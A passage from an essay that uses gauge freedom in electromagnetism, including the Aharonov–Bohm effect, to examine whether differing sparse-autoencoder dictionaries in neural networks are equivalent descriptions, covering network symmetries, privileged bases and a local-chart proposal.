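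No experiment could have decided between Maxwell's gauge and FitzGerald's, because a gauge transformation converts the potentials in one into the potentials in the other. The electric and magnetic fields respond to a moving charge with the same delay in either gauge. Physicists therefore use whichever gauge makes a calculation easier.

The usual way of calculating in quantum electrodynamics adds up contributions from all possible potentials. Each potential has infinitely many gauge-equivalent versions, so physicists must choose a gauge to get a finite answer. Adding a term based on either the Coulomb or the Lorenz condition gives finite predictions, and both conditions give the same ones.

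Wallace (2024) argues in *Gauge Invariance through Gauge Fixing* that a description within a specific gauge is itself gauge-invariant, although usually non-local. He is replying to philosophers who sometimes complain that working in a particular gauge makes an account depend on an arbitrary choice. In the Coulomb gauge, for example, if the vector potential A also vanishes far away, the magnetic field throughout space determines A at every point. Giving the value of A at one point is therefore an indirect statement about the field everywhere.

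### What the local fields leave out

Aharonov and Bohm (1959), in *Significance of Electromagnetic Potentials in the Quantum Theory*, challenged the view that the potentials were only a convenience. In the experiment they described, a beam of electrons splits in two, passes on both sides of a long, thin coil, and recombines to form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. A current in the coil produces a magnetic field inside it but essentially none outside, and a shield keeps the electrons out of the coil. Quantum theory nevertheless predicts that the fringes move when the current changes.

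Electrons behave like waves, and the fringes depend on how far the waves from the two paths are out of step. The coil changes this phase difference by the following amount:

Δ = (e/ħ)∮A·dx = eΦ/ħ

Here e is the electron's charge and ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π. The integral ∮ adds up A along the closed loop that the two paths form. The result is Φ, the magnetic flux through the coil, which for a uniform field is the field strength times the coil's cross-sectional area. The fringes move by one full spacing when Φ equals h/e, which is roughly the flux of the Earth's magnetic field through a square a hundredth of a millimetre wide.

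A gauge transformation can't change Δ. It adds the total change in χ around the loop, which is zero because χ returns to its starting value. Outside the coil, one suitable A circles the coil with strength Φ/(2πr) at distance r. Multiplying by the circumference, 2πr, gives Φ for a circle of any size. We can choose a gauge in which A vanishes along either path, but no gauge makes it vanish around the whole loop.

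Akira Tonomura and his colleagues measured the predicted shift in 1982, using a ring-shaped magnet instead of a coil. According to Hitachi, critics objected that some of the magnetic field had leaked out. In 1986 the team covered a ring six micrometres across with superconducting niobium, which kept the field inside. The fringes for electrons passing through the hole were shifted by half a spacing relative to those for electrons passing outside the ring.

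Two situations can have the same fields everywhere the electrons go and still differ observably. A gauge transformation changes nothing physical, as the nineteenth-century physicists thought. But two potentials that give the same fields in a region can still describe different situations. For example, the potentials for two different currents in the coil give the same fields outside it, and no gauge transformation turns one potential into the other.

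### Potentials, fields or loops

Physicists and philosophers still disagree about what the Aharonov–Bohm effect shows to be real. Aharonov and Bohm reasoned that the electrons never pass through the magnetic field and that interactions are local, so they proposed that the potentials are fundamental. Richard Feynman argued similarly that a field is real if one must specify it at a particle's position to work out how the particle moves, and here that field is the vector potential.

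However, infinitely many vector potentials would explain the effect equally well. *Gauge-underdetermination and shades of locality in the Aharonov-Bohm effect* (2021) accuses some defenders of the potentials of "having your cake and eating it too", because they call the potentials real but continue to change gauge freely. It is also doubtful that the potentials make the explanation local, a claim that *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (2021) calls controversial. Aharonov, who now sees the matter differently, said in an interview published as *Theoretical Discovery, Experiment, and Controversy in the Aharonov-Bohm Effect* (2025) that although the equations are local, "there is a hidden non-locality due to gauge invariance".

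One could instead treat only the fields as real, and accept that the field inside the coil acts on electrons at a distance. This avoids the surplus of potentials, but it gives up the idea that influences pass continuously from place to place, which was a main attraction of field theories.

A popular compromise takes the loop quantities to be real. For each closed loop, ∮A·dx determines a phase factor, or holonomy, which is the same in every gauge, and these phase factors are enough to predict the fringes. But facts about loops don't reduce to facts about smaller regions. If the ring-shaped region around the coil is divided into two overlapping halves, no loop inside either half goes around the coil, so the phase factors in each half are the same whether the current is on or off. The difference shows up only in loops that go around the coil, and these pass through both halves. *Is the world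 made of loops?* (2013) finds no good reason to prefer this interpretation to one based on potentials.

Gomes (2025), in *The Aharonov-Bohm effect*, argues that the puzzle comes from looking for the place where the phase difference builds up. He compares the effect to carrying an arrow around a paper cone, made by cutting a wedge out of a disc and joining the edges. The paper has no curvature except at the tip. If one slides the arrow around the tip, keeping it parallel to itself at every step, it comes back pointing in a different direction. The change equals the angle of the missing wedge, whatever the size of the loop, but the arrow never turned along the way. The local rule for keeping the arrow parallel (the covariant derivative) is what matters, and it contains information that the curvature doesn't.

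On this account, an electron's phase is like the arrow's direction and the magnetic field is like the curvature. Gomes also shows that the effect doesn't require a hole in space. In theories like those of the nuclear forces, two potentials can have the same field strength throughout an ordinary plane even though no gauge transformation connects them.

Belot (1998), in *Understanding Electromagnetism*, asks how we can learn anything about Maxwell's theory from a quantum effect, since the theory contains no quantum mechanics. Gomes replies that the loop quantity already exists in the classical theory and that the electrons are needed only to detect it. This seems right, since calculating ∮A·dx around the coil requires no quantum theory.

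Everyone agrees on the physics but not on how to picture it. Peshkin (2010), in *Aptly named Aharonov-Bohm effect has classical analogue, long history*, writes that the 1959 paper promoted the "gauge-invariant part of the vector potential" to a real physical field. Some philosophers go further. Jacobs (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Fibre Bundles*, argues that gauge properties are real because he thinks they allow an explanation in which facts about small regions determine facts about large ones. But no experiment could show that one gauge was correct and another wrong.

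### The invariance standard

Physicists usually treat different gauges or coordinate systems as different descriptions of the same physical situation. They count only invariants, the quantities that stay the same under every allowed change, as candidates for reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a general version of this principle conventional wisdom among philosophers, though they debate its exact form and justification.

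One reason for the standard is that no observation could reveal the extra facts. Another is that the theory could not predict them. If the function χ is zero until midnight and then varies in some region, the original and transformed potentials agree until midnight and differ afterwards, and both obey Maxwell's equations. If the potentials' values were real, a complete description of the world today would not determine what happens tomorrow, even though it would determine everything anyone could measure. It is more reasonable to conclude that both sets of potentials describe the same future.

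Physicists also use this standard to recognise artefacts of the coordinates. In the usual coordinates for the space around a non-rotating black hole, one term of the metric becomes infinite at the horizon. To check whether this infinity comes from the coordinates, physicists calculate a measure of curvature that has the same value in all coordinates. It is proportional to M²/r⁶, where M is the black hole's mass and r is the radial coordinate, so it is finite at the horizon and grows without limit towards the centre. The infinity at the horizon is therefore an artefact, like the missing angle at the gate, while the one at the centre is a real feature of the theory's description.

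An invariant quantity isn't necessarily real, because physicists can be wrong about which changes to allow. In Newton's physics, the time between two events is the same for all observers. In relativity, it depends on how the observer moves, and only a certain combination of time and distance is invariant. The Aharonov–Bohm effect corrected a similar mistake by showing that potentials with the same fields outside the coil are not all equivalent, because they can shift the interference fringes by different amounts.

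This practice supports realism about invariants. A realist can say that the world has definite features, that each gauge describes them correctly, and that the rest of the description is convention. Someone who accepts every gauge therefore accepts a single set of physical claims, written in many ways.

Gauge freedom does not support keeping models that conflict, as the nuclear models do about collisions between nucleons. Suppose two physicists describe the region outside the coil, one with a potential for zero flux and the other with a potential for a flux of h/2e. Both potentials give zero fields there, but they differ by more than a choice of gauge, because one predicts a bright fringe exactly where the other predicts a dark one. At most one of them is right, so physicists would not keep both as perspectives on the coil.

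Anyone who cites gauge freedom to defend keeping two decompositions has to give the rule that converts one into the other, including the feature activations, and show that it leaves the network's computation unchanged. Networks have some exact symmetries, but a difference between two dictionaries doesn't show that a symmetry relates them. For example, no change of coordinates can supply the "make sure" feature that the smaller GPT-2 dictionary lacked.

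### Coordinates that suit the problem

Two correct descriptions of a system can differ in how useful they are. A star's gravity pulls a planet straight towards the star, so in polar coordinates (r, θ) centred on the star, no force acts in the direction of increasing θ. It follows almost immediately that r² × dθ/dt stays constant, which is Kepler's law that the line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. In Cartesian coordinates, the same quantity is x × dy/dt − y × dx/dt, and it is harder to spot that this stays constant because the equations of motion for x and y each involve both coordinates.

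Polar coordinates work well here because the strength of the star's gravity depends on the distance from it but not on the direction. That symmetry holds whatever coordinates one uses. Unusually convenient coordinates can therefore be a clue to something real about the system, even though x and y coordinates describe the planet's position just as accurately.

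## Changes of basis inside a network

A network's activations are also lists of coordinates, and some of these coordinates are as arbitrary as the direction of the x axis on a map. If rival dictionaries differed only in this arbitrary choice of coordinates, keeping several would be as harmless as using several gauges. Whether they do depends on which changes of coordinates a network allows and how those changes affect a dictionary.

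### The same network in other coordinates

Suppose a layer produces the activation h and the next layer multiplies it by a table of weights W. Take any invertible matrix D, meaning a matrix whose effect another matrix, D⁻¹, undoes. Now replace h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹. The next layer computes

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

so the output is the same for every input. For example, if h = (1, 1) and W = (2, 5), the output is 7. If D triples the first number, h becomes (3, 1), W becomes (2/3, 5), and the output is still 7.

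The angles between activations do change. The activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. Tripling the first coordinate turns them into (3, 0) and (3, 1), which are about 18° apart, with a similarity of 0.95. Someone who used cosine similarity to judge how similarly a network represents two inputs would get different answers for two networks that behave identically.

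Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect of a change of basis in two small networks, one that classifies handwritten digits (the Digits dataset) and one that sorts photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). Cain multiplied the activations of the last hidden layer by an invertible matrix and adjusted the final weights to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average for Digits and 0.05 for CIFAR-10.

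Cain also listed, for each input, the ten inputs with the most similar activations. The overlap between the lists before and after the change (the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either) averaged 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 of their 11.6 distinct entries, so the change replaced about 16% of each list, not the roughly 28% that Cain infers. Stronger distortions had larger effects. When D stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the single nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of the CIFAR-10 inputs. A pure rotation changed none of the similarities, because it preserves lengths and angles.

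The last hidden layer puts unusually few limits on this experiment, because its output goes only to a linear classifier. Even there, the earlier weights usually cannot produce Dh, so D has to be an extra step in the network. Cain acknowledges that larger transformers, the type of network behind current language models, may restrict the choice of coordinates.

### What real architectures allow

Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Reordering ReLU neurons, along with the weights on both sides, leaves the network's output unchanged. So does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, because ReLU(2x) = 2 × ReLU(x). But rotating before ReLU generally gives a different result from rotating after it. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that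 by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

A transformer's layers pass information through a vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Before reading it, many models divide the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, a step called RMSNorm. A rotation doesn't change this quantity, so rotating before the division gives the same result as rotating after it. *ARO* (2026) describes the resulting symmetry, in which one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the model's output if one also adjusts every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

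In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that when the gains differ, the only rotations or reflections that fit this design reorder coordinates and flip their signs. For example, coordinate 17 of one model can be coordinate 203 of an equivalent model with its sign flipped. One has to fold the gains into the neighbouring weights to recover the other rotations.

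GPT-2 uses an older step, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. LayerNorm still allows the coordinates to be reordered, but their signs can be flipped only all together. Sweeney found that allowed relabellings changed the output scores of seven real models by at most 0.00013, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2 changed its scores by as much as 106. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes a larger family of rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed. These rotations are compatible with subtracting the average, but they too require folding in the gains.

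Attention heads, which move information between tokens, allow a much wider range of basis changes. A head compares a query vector q with a key vector k by calculating q·k. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix M and every key by the transpose of M⁻¹ leaves each q·k the same. The head then passes on value vectors, which an output matrix multiplies, so any invertible change to the values can be undone in that matrix. Many recent models encode word order by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the queries and keys then allow only a rotation and a rescaling of each pair, while the values still allow any invertible change.

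*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) counts the independent rotations that the heads of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 allow. Each of the 144 heads has two 64-dimensional spaces, and each space can rotate in 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 independent ways. The total is 580,608, or about 0.5% of the number of parameters. These rotations all act inside the heads, so they don't affect a dictionary for the residual stream.

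### Privileged bases

A basis is privileged if something about the network makes its axes different from other directions, so that one might expect features to line up with them. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately privileges the neuron basis. In *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, Bird (2026) designs functions that change only a vector's length and so treat all directions alike. One can freely rotate a layer that uses these functions, so its individual neurons lose their special status. The choice of activation function therefore partly determines whether a network has neurons worth examining one at a time.

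The case for a privileged basis in the residual stream is weaker, because only the gains single out its axes. But training could make the axes special even where the architecture does not. Transformers are usually trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, although the quantity it minimises does not. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, however large or small the slope. If the slope is (3, 1), ordinary gradient descent moves along the line through (3, 1), while Adam moves along the line through (1, 1). If we had drawn the first axis along the slope, Adam would have followed the slope too.

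Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Under gradient descent the copies stayed equivalent up to rounding error, but under Adam they separated at the first step. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which differed by 56% in relative distance.

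The choice of axes can also affect which solution Adam finds. Singh used a problem that infinitely many matrices solve exactly, and measured how far the learned matrix was from the one that generated the data. The error was 0.57 with Adam and 0.20 with a version that uses one step size for all the weights. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains a GPT-2-sized language model less well after a random rotation of the model's parameters.

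These results show that Adam can favour some axes, but not that the residual stream's features line up with them. Sweeney provides more direct evidence by comparing two separately trained language models, Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Only 28 of 896 coordinates had the same partner in the other model across several kinds of text. Ten of these pairs had opposite signs. Pushing the two coordinates of such a pair in opposite directions changed the models' outputs in somewhat similar ways, with a correlation of 0.185, compared with 0.022 for a random coordinate. A few axes therefore seem to play a similar role in both models, which would be surprising if all directions were alike. The test found no stable counterpart for the other 97% of coordinates.

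### What a change of basis does to a dictionary

With the reconstruction error e included, an activation is h = Fa + e. Multiplying both sides by D gives

Dh = (DF)a + De

The dictionary F becomes DF, and the feature activations a do not change. Multiplying the encoder's weights by D⁻¹ cancels D, so the encoder can still compute the same activations. Each feature also contributes the same amount to the next layer, because (WD⁻¹)(DF) = WF. A feature for "make sure" therefore still activates on the same words, just as strongly. Sweeney proves that an SAE transformed along with the network under an allowed relabelling keeps its feature activations and its reconstruction loss.

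A change of basis alone never produces a rival decomposition. It may change the angles between features, but it can't merge two features, split one, or make a feature respond to different text.

If two dictionaries for one layer, F and G, are the same decomposition in different bases, then G = DF for some matrix D, and both have the same feature activations a. If both also reconstruct the layer's activations exactly, then h = Ga = DFa = Dh for every activation h. If these activations span the space, D must be the identity, so G = F. Two SAEs trained from different seeds receive the same activations in the same coordinates, so a change of basis cannot explain why their features differ.

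A dictionary has some gauge freedom of its own, because one can reorder its features, or double the length of a feature and halve its activation. But matching features by cosine similarity removes this freedom, and SAEs trained from different seeds still differ after the matching.

Gauge freedom matters more when researchers compare separate networks. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of four language models without changing their behaviour, then identified the ten coordinates that mattered most for an output. These had entirely different numbers in the relabelled models, but translating the numbers back recovered all ten original coordinates. No such translation is known for SAEs trained with different seeds.

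Gauge freedom explains only some of the differences even between networks. Sweeney tried to predict the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B from those of Qwen2-1.5B. The best reordering of coordinates, with sign flips allowed, did worse than guessing the average activation. A rotation explained 15% of the variance, and an unrestricted linear map explained 47%. If the two models had been one network in different coordinates, the right map would have explained all of the variance.

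### Retraining after the change

A new SAE trained on the transformed activations may learn different features from those in the transformed dictionary, because its training objective sums the squared errors in the coordinates it receives. The transformed dictionary's squared error is ‖D(h − Fa)‖², which weights errors in some directions more heavily than before unless D is a rotation.

Suppose an SAE has only one feature and is trained on a layer that produces the activations (3, 0) and (0, 2) equally often. A feature along the first axis reconstructs (3, 0) and misses (0, 2), for a squared error of 4. A feature along the second axis would leave an error of 9, so the SAE learns the first axis. Doubling the second coordinate and halving the weights that read it doesn't change the network's behavior, but the activations become (3, 0) and (0, 4), and a new SAE trained on them learns the second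 axis. Its feature is active on the inputs where the first SAE's feature was inactive.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, provide some evidence that the choice of coordinates matters in practice. Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. In standard SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma-2-2B, whitening raised the accuracy with which a single feature could identify a property of the text from 0.757 to 0.812, but lowered the share of variance reconstructed from 0.813 to 0.772. They applied the sparsity penalty in the whitened coordinates but measured reconstruction error in the original ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the metric. They also compared scores rather than individual features, so the results don't show how many features changed.

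By the invariance standard, a feature that appears or disappears when one rescales the coordinates depends on both the network and the way error is measured. Retraining an SAE in stretched coordinates while still measuring error as Euclidean distance is like measuring distances on a Mercator map with a ruler. If the rule for measuring error changed along with the coordinates, the same dictionary would remain the best one. Distances on the ground determine the correct rule for a map, but there are several candidate rules for a network.

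In a model with RMSNorm, the architecture determines how to measure length in the residual stream, because the network divides by the ordinary root-mean-square length. The changes of basis it allows are rotations, reflections and relabellings, which all preserve squared error. This rules out Cain's distortions, so a critic can't dismiss a residual-stream dictionary just because cosine similarity depends on coordinates. The objection is stronger for ReLU neurons, because one can rescale each of them without changing the network's behaviour, and an SAE trained on them depends on that arbitrary scale.

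Another candidate is the error's effect on the output, which for a small error is roughly g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …, where eᵢ is the error in coordinate i and gᵢ is the output's sensitivity to that coordinate. If a change of basis doubles a coordinate, its error doubles and the output's sensitivity to it halves, so the sum stays the same. An SAE trained to keep this effect small, with a fixed number of active features, would have the same best dictionaries in every basis.

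Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. Whitening the activations of two equivalent networks gives the same result up to a rotation, but it can give great weight to directions in which the activations barely vary. In the Digits network, the variance ranged from 0.015 in the weakest direction to 36.6 in the strongest, so whitening stretches the weakest about 49 times as much as the strongest. Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that some of the magnified directions contain only noise. Using a standard convention makes results comparable, but doesn't show that the convention matches what the network does.

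Settling on a metric would not remove the differences between seeds either, since those SAEs already share one.

### Three features in a plane

The closest real analogue of gauge freedom is in the feature activations. With the dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal, the activation (1, 1) has feature activations (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, √2). More generally, for any number t, the feature activations

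(1 − t, 1 − t, √2 × t)

give (1, 1). Changing t adds a multiple of (−1, −1, √2), and the dictionary turns that list into zero, because the diagonal cancels the other two features. This is much like adding ∇χ to a vector potential, which leaves the magnetic field unchanged. An SAE on Pythia 160M with 16,384 features for activations of 768 numbers has at least 15,616 independent changes of this kind, although the rule that feature activations can't be negative limits how far each can go.

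The sparsity penalty then works like a gauge-fixing condition. It selects t = 1, the diagonal alone, without changing anything computed from h. The penalty can also fail to give a unique answer, as it did for the picture of a blue square and a red circle.

But physicists who use the Coulomb gauge don't claim that nature prefers potentials that satisfy the Coulomb condition. Interpretability researchers often do treat the sparse solution as informative, because they think a network represents only a few properties at a time. This is an empirical hypothesis and could be false. If it is true, the sparse solution may be correct and the others wrong, so choosing between them would not be merely a matter of convention.

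In this example, the first feature activation plus the third divided by √2 is the same for every t, and so is the second plus the third divided by √2. These sums are the two coordinates of h, and every other invariant can be calculated from them. By the invariance standard, there would be a fact about the activation but no further fact about whether the diagonal feature was present. A pluralist who treats the choice as pure convention can accept this, but has to give up the idea that each decomposition reveals something about how the network represents its input.

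### Why separately learned dictionaries are different

We can try to extend the analogy to two dictionaries, F and G, by joining them into one large dictionary. If Fa = h and Ga′ = h, then the first half alone with activations a gives h, and so does the second half alone with activations a′. Switching between the halves would then be an exact change, like the one in the plane.

Real dictionaries don't satisfy this condition, because each has its own error. If Fa = h − e and Ga′ = h − e′, the two reconstructions differ by e − e′. The TopK SAEs on GPT-2 each missed about 11% of the variance, so if two of them had uncorrelated errors, their reconstructions would differ by about 22% of the variance. Putting one reconstruction into GPT-2 instead of the other could then change its predictions, whereas a change of gauge in physics never changes predictions.

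Writing h = Fa + e = Ga′ + e′ and treating the errors as part of the descriptions restores the exact relation, but this works for any dictionary, even one with random directions, because e makes up whatever Fa misses. Two descriptions related in this way need to agree only on h, the vector they both describe.

There is also no general rule for translating a into a′. One could rebuild the activation from a and pass it to the other SAE's encoder, but this would lose anything in e, such as the information about "make sure" that the smaller GPT-2 dictionary lacked.

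The subspaces that recur across seeds come closer to real gauge freedom. If two sets of axes span exactly the same plane, a matrix can convert coordinates from one set to the other without loss. If SAEs differ only in their axes within a shared subspace, it may be a mistake to ask which axes are right. This would apply at most to the unstable features in GPT-2, and only approximately. It doesn't apply when dictionaries contain different information or imply that the network uses different algorithms.

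### Local dictionaries joined by transition maps

In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) proposes replacing a layer's single dictionary with an atlas of local descriptions, or charts, one for each kind of context. Transition maps translate between charts where they overlap. If translating around a closed loop of charts changes any direction, no choice of local axes can make all the transitions trivial at once. Similarly, an arrow carried around the tip of a paper cone without being turned can return pointing in a different direction.

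To test the idea, Javidnia collected about 200,000 activations from one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, using prose, web text and code, and grouped them by similarity into 128 clusters. The chart for each cluster consists of the 32 directions in which its activations vary most. Activations near the border between two clusters have coordinates in both charts. Javidnia fitted a linear map from one set of coordinates to the other and found the rotation closest to that map. He compared this rotation with a second one, calculated only from how the two sets of axes line up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mismatch between the two rotations averaged 0.20, with a maximum of 0.37. The average was 0.24 in a Qwen model and 0.17 in a Gemma model.

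Javidnia then multiplied the mismatches around 84 loops of clusters. A score of 0 would mean no net rotation, and a completely random rotation would score about 1. The average was 0.55 for Llama, 0.69 for Qwen and 0.55 for Gemma. Some of the measured rotation comes from poorly determined maps. When he kept only the better determined ones, Llama's average fell to 0.46, but only 17 loops remained.

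The loop scores are hard to interpret because the paper's definition makes them depend on the choice of local axes. Each mismatch is a rotation expressed in the axes of the cluster where that step begins. If a loop passes through three clusters and each mismatch is a 10° turn in the same plane, the total is 30°. Reversing one of the two axes in one cluster changes its 10° to −10° and the total to 10°. The method Javidnia uses to find the 32 directions doesn't determine which way each axis points. Multiplying the transition maps themselves around each loop would avoid the problem. The mismatch scores for pairs of clusters are unaffected, because reversing an axis changes both rotations in the same way.

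Javidnia learned sparse dictionaries within clusters to study interference, the overlap between features that share too few dimensions. If k unit vectors lie in r dimensions, their squared overlaps, counting each pair twice, add up to at least k²/r − k. For the three features in the plane, this minimum is 1.5 and the actual total is 2. Javidnia weighted the overlaps by how much each pair of features jointly affects the model's predictions. He could guarantee some interference in 35 of the 40 Llama clusters he examined. A score meant to indicate overcrowding rose with the measured interference in Llama (a correlation of 0.63), but not in Qwen or Gemma.

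The transition maps therefore don't yet connect sparse dictionaries, and nobody has shown that a feature in one cluster can be translated into features in another. Javidnia also notes that the maps are linear, that the mismatch depends on which second rotation is used for comparison, and that a nonzero loop score proves nothing about the underlying shape of the representation. In addition, two charts of 32 directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions may cover partly different subspaces, and the closest rotation between their coordinates can't show how much of an activation lies outside one of them.

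If such an atlas succeeded, a layer would have many dictionaries, each for its own kind of text, and they would have to agree wherever two kinds of text overlap. SAEs trained from different seeds on the same text overlap everywhere, so to belong to one atlas they would need a transition map that worked on every input.
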